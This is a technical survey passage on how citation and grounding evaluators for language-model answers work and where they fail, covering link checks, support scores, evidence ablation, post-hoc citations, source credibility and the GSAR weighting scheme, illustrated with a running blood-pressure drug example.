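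## Do evaluators check where the support comes from?

An assistant can use citations to show an editor where its claims come from. In the blood pressure answer, it might cite the trial report for the 240 adults and the press release for the two weeks. A thorough evaluator would check that each cited source exists and supports its claim. It would also check that the answer or verdict depended on the source, and that the source is reliable and independent of the others. Most work on citations covers only existence and support.

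### Does the source exist?

An ordinary program can check whether a link works. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* counts a link as accessible if the web server returns status code 200, which means that the page loaded, though it may still be the wrong page.

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to an internal assistant at Bloomberg. An answer failed if it cited any link that the search step had not returned. On about 500 real questions from staff, 18 to 54 percent of answers failed with ordinary prompts. Telling the smaller of two models to cite a source after every sentence raised its failure rate from 31 to 54 percent.

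Their remedy is to have the model copy relevant passages word for word before it writes the answer. A program then compares each passage with the document it supposedly came from:

overlap = five-word sequences in the passage that also appear in the document ÷ all five-word sequences in the passage

The program keeps a passage if the overlap is above 0.7 and trims it to the matching words if the overlap is lower. If nothing matches, it looks in the other retrieved documents, corrects the link if it finds the passage there, and otherwise deletes the passage. The model writes its answer from the remaining passages. With this procedure, no answer cited a link outside the search results.

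Matching words is only a loose check on facts, though. Suppose the model copied the sentence "Two people on the drug stopped taking it because of dizziness" but changed the last word to "nausea". Six of the seven five-word sequences would still match, so the overlap would be 0.86 and the program would keep the false passage.

### Does the source support the claim?

Many later measures build on a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) developed at Google in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement meets it if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The reader must first be able to tell what the statement means. "He was 25 years old" can be checked only once the reader knows it refers to George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall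 Music* came out. A passage with his birth date and the album's release date then supports it.

The standard deliberately excludes source quality. A claim that a drug works within two weeks passes if a press release says it does.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the standard into two automatic scores for its benchmark, ALCE. An entailment model checks whether the cited passages support each sentence.

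- citation recall = sentences that their cited passages, read together, support ÷ all sentences
- citation precision = relevant citations on supported sentences ÷ all citations

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. Suppose the assistant had written each of its five claims as a sentence, with these citations:

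| Claim | Sources cited | Supported by them? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 adults | A | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Lowered by 8 mmHg | A, B | yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Within two weeks | B | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 4. Nobody stopped | A, B | no | 0 of 2 |
| 5. Stroke risk | none | no | none |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 0.60, and precision is 3 out of 6, or 0.50. Leaving the stroke claim without a citation lowers recall but not precision. The press release adds nothing to the claim about 8 mmHg, so citing it there lowers precision.

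The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, even the best models of 2023 gave answers that lacked complete support about half the time.

Both scores handle partial support badly. If the assistant had joined claims 1 and 4 in one sentence, that sentence would get a recall of 0 even though half of it is right. A citation that backs half of a sentence counts as irrelevant if other citations back the whole sentence.

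*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring single claims. Its system writes illustrated technical reports, then revises or deletes claims that the cited references don't support. This raised citation recall from 60.9 to 73.8 percent and precision from 67.2 to 75.5 percent. Recall was 94.6 percent among claims in paragraphs with at least one citation, so most of the remaining failures came from missing citations.

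But Wyvern compares each claim with every reference cited in its paragraph. If a paragraph cited both documents, the claim about two weeks would pass even if its own sentence cited only the trial report. Checking smaller claims makes the verdict more precise, but pooling the references makes it harder to tell which source supports each claim.

LLM judges can also confuse a source's topic with its support for a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a page defining it as an infinite one. The page is relevant but contradicts the claim. Six LLM judges labeled the benchmark's citations for both relevance and support. They disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 of them about relevance, most often when a source was on topic but factually wrong.

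### Reading the sources in full

ALCE's evaluator already has the cited passages. For answers that cite the open web, the judge has to find the sources first. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a judge that does this for conversations about law, research and medicine:

1. An LLM extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. The judge searches the web, reviews five results at a time, and refines its query if the evidence is insufficient, for up to five rounds.
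3. It downloads full web pages and PDFs, then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.
4. It decides separately whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. For example, one answer cited a real paper for the claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to that paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

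The benchmark also covers programming, where the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead of checking citations. Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search at 38.2 percent. Both models date from late 2025. The next table separates the two kinds of failure on the research questions.

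| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source doesn't fully support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, both models almost always cited real sources, but half of GPT-5.2's claims still failed the support check. Testing whether links work would miss most of these failures.

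Claude's lower rate may partly reflect its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open. An assistant could therefore improve its score by citing an encyclopedia instead of the original study, even though some readers would consider the encyclopedia a worse source.

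Two human annotators checked about 120 research claims. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 percent of verdicts about whether the source exists and 87.9 percent of verdicts about whether it supports the claim. An older method that reads only search result snippets reached 81.8 percent on support, so reading full sources helps. The judge ignores claims without citations, whereas ALCE counts them as failures.

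### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

An LLM judge's training data probably included the fact that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, so the judge might label claim 5 as supported even though neither document mentions strokes. On claims that are true and also appear in the source, a judge that relies on its training looks as accurate as one that checks the source.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) shows that accuracy is a poor measure of whether an evaluator checks where support comes from. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 81.0 percent of 63 real-world claims without seeing any evidence. Evidence chosen by people raised this to 87.3 percent, a gain of only four claims. With evidence from a simple keyword search, accuracy fell to 38.1 percent, so the model did respond to the evidence. Some of those errors may have been reasonable, since a judge that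 sees only irrelevant text can justifiably answer that the evidence is insufficient.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this in four steps:

1. The model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences it relied on.
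2. A program deletes those sentences from the source.
3. The model checks the same claim against what is left.
4. The program deletes any newly cited sentences and repeats the check, for four rounds of deletion in total.

Every claim in the test starts out as either supported or refuted. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer that it doesn't have enough information. The researchers measure how much of its original accuracy it keeps:

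accuracy kept after round *r* = accuracy after round *r* ÷ accuracy before any deletion

A lower figure is better here. The table shows results on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia.

| Model | Original accuracy | Kept after round 1 | Kept after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
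| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

A judge can be right to keep its verdict after one round, because another sentence may support the same claim. That is less likely after four rounds, so the last column is stronger evidence that GPT-4o-mini and the original Llama rely partly on memory. All the models tested are small or old, and current judges may behave differently.

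Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL, which shows the model each claim twice, once with the full source and once without the supporting sentences. The model learns to give the correct label and cite the evidence when it has the full source, and to answer "not enough information" when the supporting sentences are missing. Before training, three other LLMs look for supporting sentences that the human annotators missed, so that the shortened source doesn't still contain the answer. The trained model also relied on the evidence for claims about science, climate and COVID-19, on which it had no training. With the supporting sentences removed, it kept 4 to 8 percent of its accuracy on those claims after one round of training and none after four.

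The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning exaggerates REAL's advantage. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the ordinary model apparently never saw that answer in training. Its 89 percent may reflect that it had learned never to abstain, whether or not it was relying on memory. REAL also trains on almost exactly what the test measures.

Before any deletion, REAL was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the climate claims (74.9 percent against 84.5 percent). That gap would matter for a fact-checker. It matters less for a faithfulness evaluator if the lost accuracy came from verdicts the model had remembered, because such an evaluator should reject even true claims that its source doesn't support.

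### Citations attached after the answer

A model can also answer from memory and have citations added later. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions without documents, then used a program to attach the best-matching passage to each statement. These answers were nearly as correct as those written with documents, but their citation recall was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent.

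Citations added after an answer is written sometimes score about as well as those written with it. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers from documents and cited them, and a much smaller model then added its own citations to the same answers. The two sets scored 59.7 and 59.8 on ALCE's combined measure of recall and precision. The score can't show whether a citation was written with the answer or added later.

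Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced the statement. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. The citation would be correct, but the document had no part in the answer. (Here "faithful" describes the link between a citation and the way the model produced its answer.)

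To look for such citations, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered real search questions from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of another document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
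4. The researchers counted how often the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model gave the same statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had first cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often justifies an answer it already has by citing documents with matching words.

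The paper's summary overstates the result by calling up to 57 percent of citations unfaithful. That figure comes from documents the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it isn't the rate in normal use. The altered document also contained the phrase, and the experiment can't rule out that the model read it there. Command R+ writes its answer without citations before writing a version with them, which may make it more likely than other models to match sources to text it has already written.

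A late citation that supports a claim is as useful as any other to a reader checking that claim, but it is a poor record of how the model produced the answer. If the trial report contained an error, a developer couldn't use such citations to find all the answers the report had influenced.

### How good is the source?

*Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included judging whether a source is reliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for typically treating retrieved sources as equally reliable. It measures both source credibility and groundedness to find answers that match their sources but rest on disinformation.

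Evaluators usually judge the website. For their Japanese benchmark, Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from web domains that an outside institution had vetted. They excluded blogs and microblogs because it is often unclear who wrote them or takes responsibility for them. *WildSEEK* (2026), which tests how well models find information, takes its source ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. These ratings cover only Western sources, and the benchmark reports them separately from factuality.

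A rating for a whole website is weak evidence of how reliable a particular page is. If a respected newspaper reprinted the press release about the blood pressure drug, the maker's claim would get the newspaper's rating, while the trial report would get the maker's rating if it were hosted on the maker's website.

Language models favor some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Most models favored information attributed to government agencies and newspapers over information attributed to individuals and social media users.

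Repetition reversed this preference. The next table covers cases where a government agency gave one version and social media users gave another. The shift is the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with presenting each version once from one source.

| How the social media version appeared | Shift | Source the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 | government |
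| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 | social media |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 | social media |

Adding a second user hardly mattered unless the text was repeated, and repeating it under the same user's name had almost as much effect as repeating it under a new one. Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Training worked better, cutting the effect by 79 percent in one comparison using a small model that also received a prompt about credibility, but that model's preference for government sources fell by about a quarter.

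These models answered multiple-choice questions rather than checking claims. LLM judges are often similar models, so they might be more likely to accept a claim when the sources include both a press release and an article that repeats it than when they include the release alone. Schuster and colleagues did not test this.

Judges also tend to miss conflicts between sources, as the tribunal experiment showed. Some conflicts are between versions of the same document, and these led to some of the flagged claims in the cardiology study. If an evaluator returned only "contradicted", the editor couldn't tell from that label that the versions disagreed.

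### Counting a shared origin once

GauntletScore, the checker by Hobbs and Hinson, has a rule for sources that repeat each other. It checks a claim in five steps:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and which parts need checking.
2. The system asks Readers A and B a closed question about each part, with a fixed set of answers. It also asks Reader C unless A and B are both highly confident that the claim is supported.
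3. It stores every answer with the model that gave it, the source and the strength of the evidence.
4. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies the odds by a limited factor for each piece of evidence. Evidence with a common origin counts once.
5. It accepts a contradiction only if two readers agree, and settles other disagreements by a weighted vote.

If the press release multiplies the odds that the drug works within two weeks by 4 (an invented figure), even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If the system also counted a newspaper article based on the release as separate evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Counting the shared origin once keeps the probability at 80 percent.

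The rule helps only if the system detects that the article came from the release, which may be difficult if the article doesn't mention the release. Hobbs and Hinson keep their rules and code private, so outsiders can't see how the system makes that connection.

GauntletScore scored 79.51 percent on LLM-AggreFact (95 percent interval, 78.47 to 80.53), level with the best published model. Hobbs and Hinson fixed the design before the test and ran every claim once. GauntletScore did slightly better than Reader C alone, but the difference was within the margin of error.

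The test does not show that tracking origin improves verdicts. The benchmark supplies the text for each claim, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off retrieval and the weighing of several sources. With those parts off, GauntletScore would check the two-week claim against the press release much as other checkers do. To test the rule, one would need to run the system on claims with several sources, including copies, and compare its verdicts with the rule on and off. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system, have released its verdicts but not the system, so other researchers can't run that comparison.

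The stored answers have already helped find mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson traced each verdict to the step that decided it and found that a rule for comparing numbers had rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. The rule may still have helped balanced accuracy, because unsupported claims are much rarer in the benchmark, but a developer would at least know which rule to check.

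Outside the benchmark, GauntletScore also produces a report that lists the sources for each claim, their ranking and the passages it relied on. An editor checking the two-week claim could see that its only support was the maker's press release, even if the verdict was "supported".

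## Does weighting claims by type of evidence improve the score?

When each claim comes with a list of sources, the editor has to decide how much each source should count. GSAR (Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning), which Kamelhar designed at Oracle for AI agents that investigate computer failures, makes that decision part of the score. Kamelhar objects that HHEM, RAGAS and loops such as Reflexion treat all support as interchangeable and don't determine what the system should do next. GSAR instead weights each claim by its type of evidence and uses the final score to select one of three actions.

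### Classes and weights

An LLM judge reads a report and the raw evidence, splits the report into claims, and labels each claim grounded (supported by the evidence), ungrounded (absent from the evidence), contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim adds a valid perspective that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims. For example, if one claim links a slowdown to an overloaded processor, a claim that links it to a regional network problem could be complementary.

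The judge also gives each claim an evidence type, and a program looks up the weight. These are the defaults in Kamelhar's documentation.

| Evidence type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matches a row of a tool's output | 1.00 |
| Cites a specific field in the results of an agent's step | 0.95 |
| Refers to the alert that started the investigation | 0.90 |
| Adds a complementary finding | 0.85 |
| Combines the findings of several agents | 0.80 |
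| Reports that something was not found | 0.70 |
| Is the model's own inference | 0.60 |
| Is textbook knowledge | 0.60 |

Kamelhar set these weights by judgment and advises users to adjust them using 100 to 200 reports that people have graded. The types mostly describe how a claim entered the report, not how far a reader should trust its source. A search tool returned both the trial report and the press release, so claims from either could get a weight of 1.00. To weight the two differently, a developer would have to add types of source.

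### The score and the three actions

Let G, U, X and K be the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The score is

S = (G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

The factor ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much contradicted claims count. Its default is 0.5. A report without claims scores 0.5.

Suppose a developer scoring the blood pressure answer chooses weights of 1.0 for the trial report, 0.5 for the press release and 0.3 for general knowledge. The claim about dropouts gets a weight of 1.0 because the trial report contradicts it.

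| Claim | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 adults | grounded | 1.0 |
| 2. Lowered by 8 mmHg | grounded | 1.0 |
| 3. Within two weeks | grounded | 0.5 |
| 4. Nobody stopped | contradicted | 1.0 |
| 5. Stroke risk | ungrounded | 0.3 |

S = 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 2.5 ÷ 3.3 = 0.76

The score then selects an action:

- Proceed (0.80 and above): release the report unchanged.
- Regenerate (from 0.65 up to 0.80): rewrite the report from the evidence already collected, at the cost of one more call to a language model.
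- Replan (below 0.65): revise the investigation and send agents to collect more evidence, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much.

At a score of 0.76, the system would rewrite the answer. With ρ set to 0, the score would be 2.5 ÷ 2.8, or 0.89, and readers would see the false claim that nobody stopped taking the drug.

The rewrite might not remove that claim, because Kamelhar defines regenerating as keeping the same set of claims and changing only how the report presents them. Under that definition, the false claim would survive and the answer would score 0.76 again. The pseudocode limits replans to two but sets no overall limit on rewrites, so the system could keep rewriting the answer indefinitely.

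An appendix to the same paper describes a rewrite that drops or softens the faulty claims, with a replan expected if that fails. This version could remove the false claim, but, as in other correction loops, just deleting both faulty claims would produce a perfect score.

Keeping contradicted claims in the denominator stops the evaluator from ignoring a contradiction that is still in the report. Kamelhar also argues that it stops a writer from raising the score by leaving those claims out, but the judge can't count a claim that the writer has deleted. Deleting claim 4 alone raises the score from 0.76 to 0.89.

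### Problems with the formula

When ρ is below 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded claim of the same weight. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and every claim has weight 1, a report with one grounded claim and one contradicted claim scores 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, while a report with one grounded claim and one ungrounded claim scores 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. The first report would only be rewritten, while the second would get a new investigation. Li and Song's argument implies that the contradiction should lower the score more, because it is stronger evidence of error than a lack of support. Setting ρ above 1 would do this and keep the score between 0 and 1, but Kamelhar's definition doesn't allow it.

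The weights have no effect when every claim is grounded. According to Kamelhar's Property 6, replacing a grounded tool reading with a grounded inference always lowers the score. Write N for the numerator, D for the denominator and Δ for the change in weight, which is negative. The score then changes by

Δ(D − N) ÷ (D(D + Δ))

If the report contains no ungrounded or contradicted claims, D equals N and the change is zero. A report made only of grounded inferences therefore scores 1, the same as a report made only of tool readings. An answer consisting only of the press release's claim about two weeks would also score 1. This exception appears in the paper's proof but not in its statement of the property.

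Dividing the grounded weight by the number of claims would fix this, since the press release's claim on its own would then score 0.5. But a report made entirely of sound inferences would score 0.60 at the default weights and always trigger a replan.

Low weights also reduce the penalty for unsupported claims. With a weight of 1 for every claim, the blood pressure answer would score 3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67. The chosen weights raise this to 0.76, mainly because the stroke claim counts only 0.3 against the answer. The difference between a trial and a press release has little effect on the score by comparison. If the trial report had supported the claim about two weeks, the score would have been 0.79, and the action would have been the same.

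Kamelhar suggests that users with strict requirements lower the weights for inference and textbook knowledge toward zero, so that only observed evidence counts. This could make the score less strict, because unsupported inferences with a weight of zero also drop out of the denominator. A report with one tool reading and ten unsupported guesses would then score 1.

Another problem is that a contradicted claim's weight depends on how the model made the claim and ignores the strength of the evidence against it. In Oracle's code example, *GSAR Typed Grounding*, a contradicted claim that a processor overload was brief gets the 0.60 weight of an inference, even though a log in Kamelhar's version of the example shows that the overload continued.

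Small changes of these kinds would be enough to release the blood pressure answer with its false claim intact.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 ÷ 3.3 | 0.76 | regenerate |
| Give general knowledge a weight of 0 | 2.5 ÷ 3.0 | 0.83 | proceed |
| Treat the dropout claim as an inference, with a weight of 0.3 | 2.5 ÷ 2.95 | 0.85 | proceed |
| Classify the stroke claim as complementary | 2.8 ÷ 3.3 | 0.85 | proceed |
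| Add "neither document mentions liver damage", with a weight of 0.7 | 3.2 ÷ 4.0 | 0.80 | proceed |

### Tests on single claims

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, whose claims are each labeled "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information". For each claim, a program retrieved five passages and an LLM judge classified the claim.

A report with only one claim can't test the weights, because the claim's weight cancels out. The score is 1 if the claim is grounded or complementary and 0 if it is ungrounded or contradicted. A few scores fell in between because judges sometimes split a FEVER claim into parts. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, giving every type the same weight left the number of passes unchanged at 100 of 200.

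Removing the complementary class and counting its claims as ungrounded cut the number of passes from 100 to 18. Kamelhar presents this as the strongest argument for having four classes. But FEVER has no complementary class, so its labels can't show that the extra passes were correct. Opus put 44 percent of the claims labeled "not enough information" in the complementary class, and a claim in that class gets a perfect score when scored on its own, so at least some of the extra passes went to claims that the evidence could not settle.

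The effect nearly disappeared in a larger test. On 1,000 claims, with the same judge and single-claim setup, removing the class lowered the pass rate by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 41 points in the smaller test. Opus classified 6 percent of refuted claims as contradicted in the smaller test and 37 percent in the larger one. Kamelhar does not explain these differences. One passage in the paper reports an effect of no more than 2.1 points in both tests, which contradicts the paper's table.

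Setting ρ to 0 raised the average score by 0.058 with three of the four judges in the larger test. Under the formula, setting ρ to 0 can't lower a score, so this agreement mostly reflects the arithmetic, though Kamelhar treats it as evidence that the contradiction factor works whichever judge a developer chooses. Much of the rise probably comes from how the program handles 0 ÷ 0. The formula gives this result when a report's only claim is contradicted and ρ is 0, and the program replaces it with 0.5.

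In the larger study, four runs lost access to their language models and switched without warning to a simple rule-based judge. From the scores alone, their identical output would have looked like agreement between independent judges. Kamelhar found the problem by inspecting the stored classifications.

### Tests on summaries with deliberate errors

To test the weights, Kamelhar had a model write summaries of three to five sentences about each FEVER claim. Honest summaries had average scores between about 0.96 and 0.99, and changing the formula made almost no difference. Kamelhar then told the model to include at least one supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support, and one confident statement that went beyond the evidence. The table shows the results for 200 of these adversarial summaries per judge.

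| Judge | Proceed | Regenerate | Replan | Average score | Change with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 | −0.08 |

The number of passes ranged from 24 to 135, although every summary was supposed to contain an overreach. The runs shared the same prompts but may have used different summaries, which could explain part of the range. Still, a threshold of 0.80 isn't equally strict with every judge, and Kamelhar advises resetting it after changing judges.

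The summaries in the last column contain deliberate errors, so a higher score for them is not an improvement. Kamelhar nonetheless counts the column as evidence for the weights, because scores fell without them. Unsupported claims are often inferences, which have low weights, so the weighted formula probably scored these summaries higher by giving their errors less weight.

The middle action, "regenerate", would save money if rewriting works, but the experiment didn't measure how often a rewrite would have fixed the summary. Without this action, 52 to 84 more of each judge's 200 summaries (the counts in the "regenerate" column) would have triggered a new investigation.

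Kamelhar also compared GSAR's scores with grades from a separate LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, on 50 items of each kind. GSAR used GPT-5.4 as its judge.

| Items | Correlation with the grader | 95% interval | Agreement on whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | +0.53 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 100% |
| Adversarial summaries | −0.24 | −0.49 to 0.02 | 48% |

The correlation for single claims is weaker evidence than it appears, because the grader received GSAR's own classification of each claim. With a second grading prompt, written from an engineer's point of view, that correlation fell to 0.25, while the correlation for adversarial summaries was almost unchanged at −0.25.

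On the adversarial summaries, the grader gave nearly everything a low mark, averaging 1.52 out of 5, so the correlation is uncertain. Kamelhar attributes the disagreement to a problem with the evidence types. GPT-5.4 often classified statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, with a weight of 0.70, so a summary with invented details could still score well if it also contained several true statements about what the evidence lacked.

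### Comparison with HHEM and RAGAS

On the same 200 FEVER claims, HHEM and RAGAS flagged far more of the refuted claims than GSAR classified as contradicted. RAGAS and this version of GSAR both used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Evaluator | Refuted claims caught | What counted as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 100% | a score below 0.5 |
| RAGAS | 63% | a score below 0.5 |
| GSAR | 24% | the "contradicted" class |

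Kamelhar replies that this measure favors evaluators with a single low-score category. GSAR can put a refuted claim in the ungrounded class, which counts as a miss even though the claim alone would score 0 and fail. The reply is fair if the goal is to block false claims, but judging that would require the share of refuted claims that GSAR let through, which Kamelhar does not report. The reply also doesn't justify using four classes, because GSAR was supposed to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

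Kamelhar describes HHEM as trained on FEVER, which also gave it an advantage. Vectara lists FEVER among the training data for an earlier version of HHEM. Kamelhar recommends HHEM or RAGAS for users who need only a yes-or-no answer, and GSAR for systems that must choose what to do about a report with many claims.

Neither comparison shows whether the weights make GSAR more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to collect human judgments of real reports and see whether weighted or unweighted scores match them better. Kamelhar proposes a comparison with human grades as future work.

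### Weighing the quality of sources

Some evaluators judge the source itself. The blood pressure example needs this more than it needs a distinction between tool readings and inferences. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses an 11-point checklist to assess the methods of scientific studies, including their data and statistics. Its score gives more weight to higher-quality and more diverse evidence, and requires more evidence for extraordinary claims. Such a checklist could distinguish a controlled trial from a press release even if the same search tool returned both.

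*MedRAGChecker* (2026), which Kamelhar calls the closest published relative of GSAR's weights, uses a classifier to compare each medical claim with the retrieved text and another component to compare it with a database of biomedical facts. It then combines the results into one support score. A developer who stored only that score could not tell whether the support came from the text or the database.

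There is little evidence yet on how much taking source quality into account improves results. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting documents and normally treats every document equally. In a preliminary experiment, a model assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment used a single small model, so it doesn't rule out larger gains where reliable and unreliable sources disagree more often.

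A developer can also change how much credit a claim gets without considering its source. The faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) gives half credit for partial support and full credit for common knowledge. Under those rules, the blood pressure answer could score 0.80, because the stroke claim would count as supported. GSAR would count that claim against the answer unless the judge called it complementary.

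### Separate checks for inferred claims

Instead of giving inferences less credit, an evaluator can check them differently. Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*, have GPT-4o split a summary into claims and sort them into three groups:

- Extractive claims, which the source directly supports or refutes. Two small classifiers, LettuceDetect and a MiniCheck model, check them, and a claim fails only if both reject it.
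- Inferential claims, which require reasoning. GPT-4o collects relevant facts, writes numbered steps from those facts to a conclusion, and checks each step.
- Unverifiable claims, such as opinions and general knowledge unrelated to the source's subject. The system leaves them out.

The summary passes only if every remaining claim passes. If the blood pressure answer had said that the drug beat the placebo by 5 mmHg, the system could list the drops of 8 and 3 mmHg as facts and the subtraction as a step, so an editor could see how it reached the verdict. It would probably leave out the claim about stroke because it would treat that as general knowledge.

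Oomen and colleagues tested the system on five datasets from LLM-AggreFact. They also tested versions that sent every claim through the same check. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Evaluator | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluTree, separate checks | 68.5 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| HalluTree, all claims treated as extractive | 58.4 | 80.1 | 67.2 |
| HalluTree, all claims treated as inferential | 63.0 | 83.0 | 72.6 |
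| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 65.5 | 83.0 | 76.1 |

Using separate checks for different types of claims worked better than using either check for all of them, but the full HalluTree system still scored 1.5 points below Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which needs only one model. HalluTree also needs several language model calls for each summary, and a sorting error can send a claim to the wrong check.

The gains don't closely follow the share of inferential claims. On WiCE, 58 percent of the claims were inferential, and separate checks scored 3.6 points higher than treating every claim as extractive. On AggreFact-CNN, only 2.1 percent were inferential, but the gain was 10.1 points. AggreFact-CNN has so few unsupported summaries that catching about 12 more would account for the whole gain. Sorting the claims by type may itself have helped, because a claim that the source neither directly supports nor refutes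 is often an unsupported addition.

### Grades that can only go down

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) replaces numerical weights with four grades: Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A program can lower a claim's grade but never raise it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

Suppose an assistant combined the trial's figure with the maker's press release to conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg within two weeks. If the figure were Verified and the press release's claim only Plausible, the conclusion could be Plausible at best. GSAR has no such rule. At its default settings, a claim that combines several agents' findings gets a weight of 0.80, even if one of those findings is an inference weighted 0.60.

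The rule's drawbacks are that one weak premise lowers a conclusion's grade however strong the other premises are, and that several Plausible sources can't raise a claim to Supported even when they agree.

In Ren's system, a claim can become Verified only if a tool has returned the data behind it. A language model writes a proof that the answer follows from the data, and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, checks every step. If the proof fails, the system withholds the answer.

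Ren tested this on questions about tables, including a test with values altered to conflict with what models had learned in training. One table gave Egypt's population as 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up that number and Yemen's 25,252,000, and still answered that Egypt had more people. With proof checking, it answered Yemen. Across 20 such comparisons with extreme changes, Sonnet followed the table 16 times with tools alone and 20 times with proof checking. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it all 20 times with tools alone, so the benefit depends on the model.

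Sonnet answered 114 of 120 ordinary questions correctly with the same tools and all 120 with proof checking. But the proof-checking system also received a formal version of each question, which settled ambiguities such as whether "which time" meant a date or an hour. When Sonnet wrote the formal version itself, it got 84.2 percent right. In 3.3 percent of cases, the system certified a wrong answer because Sonnet had mistranslated the question.

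A proof can't guarantee that the source is true, and it depends on trusted rules for interpreting each table. If a rule treats the wrong column as a country's population, the system can certify a false answer.

Ren's experiments tested the conditions for the Verified grade, and the system either verified an answer or withheld it. The experiments didn't test whether the lower grades help readers judge mixed evidence. Ren also proposes lowering a claim from Verified to Supported when sources disagree, but hasn't tested this. Every experiment used a single table.
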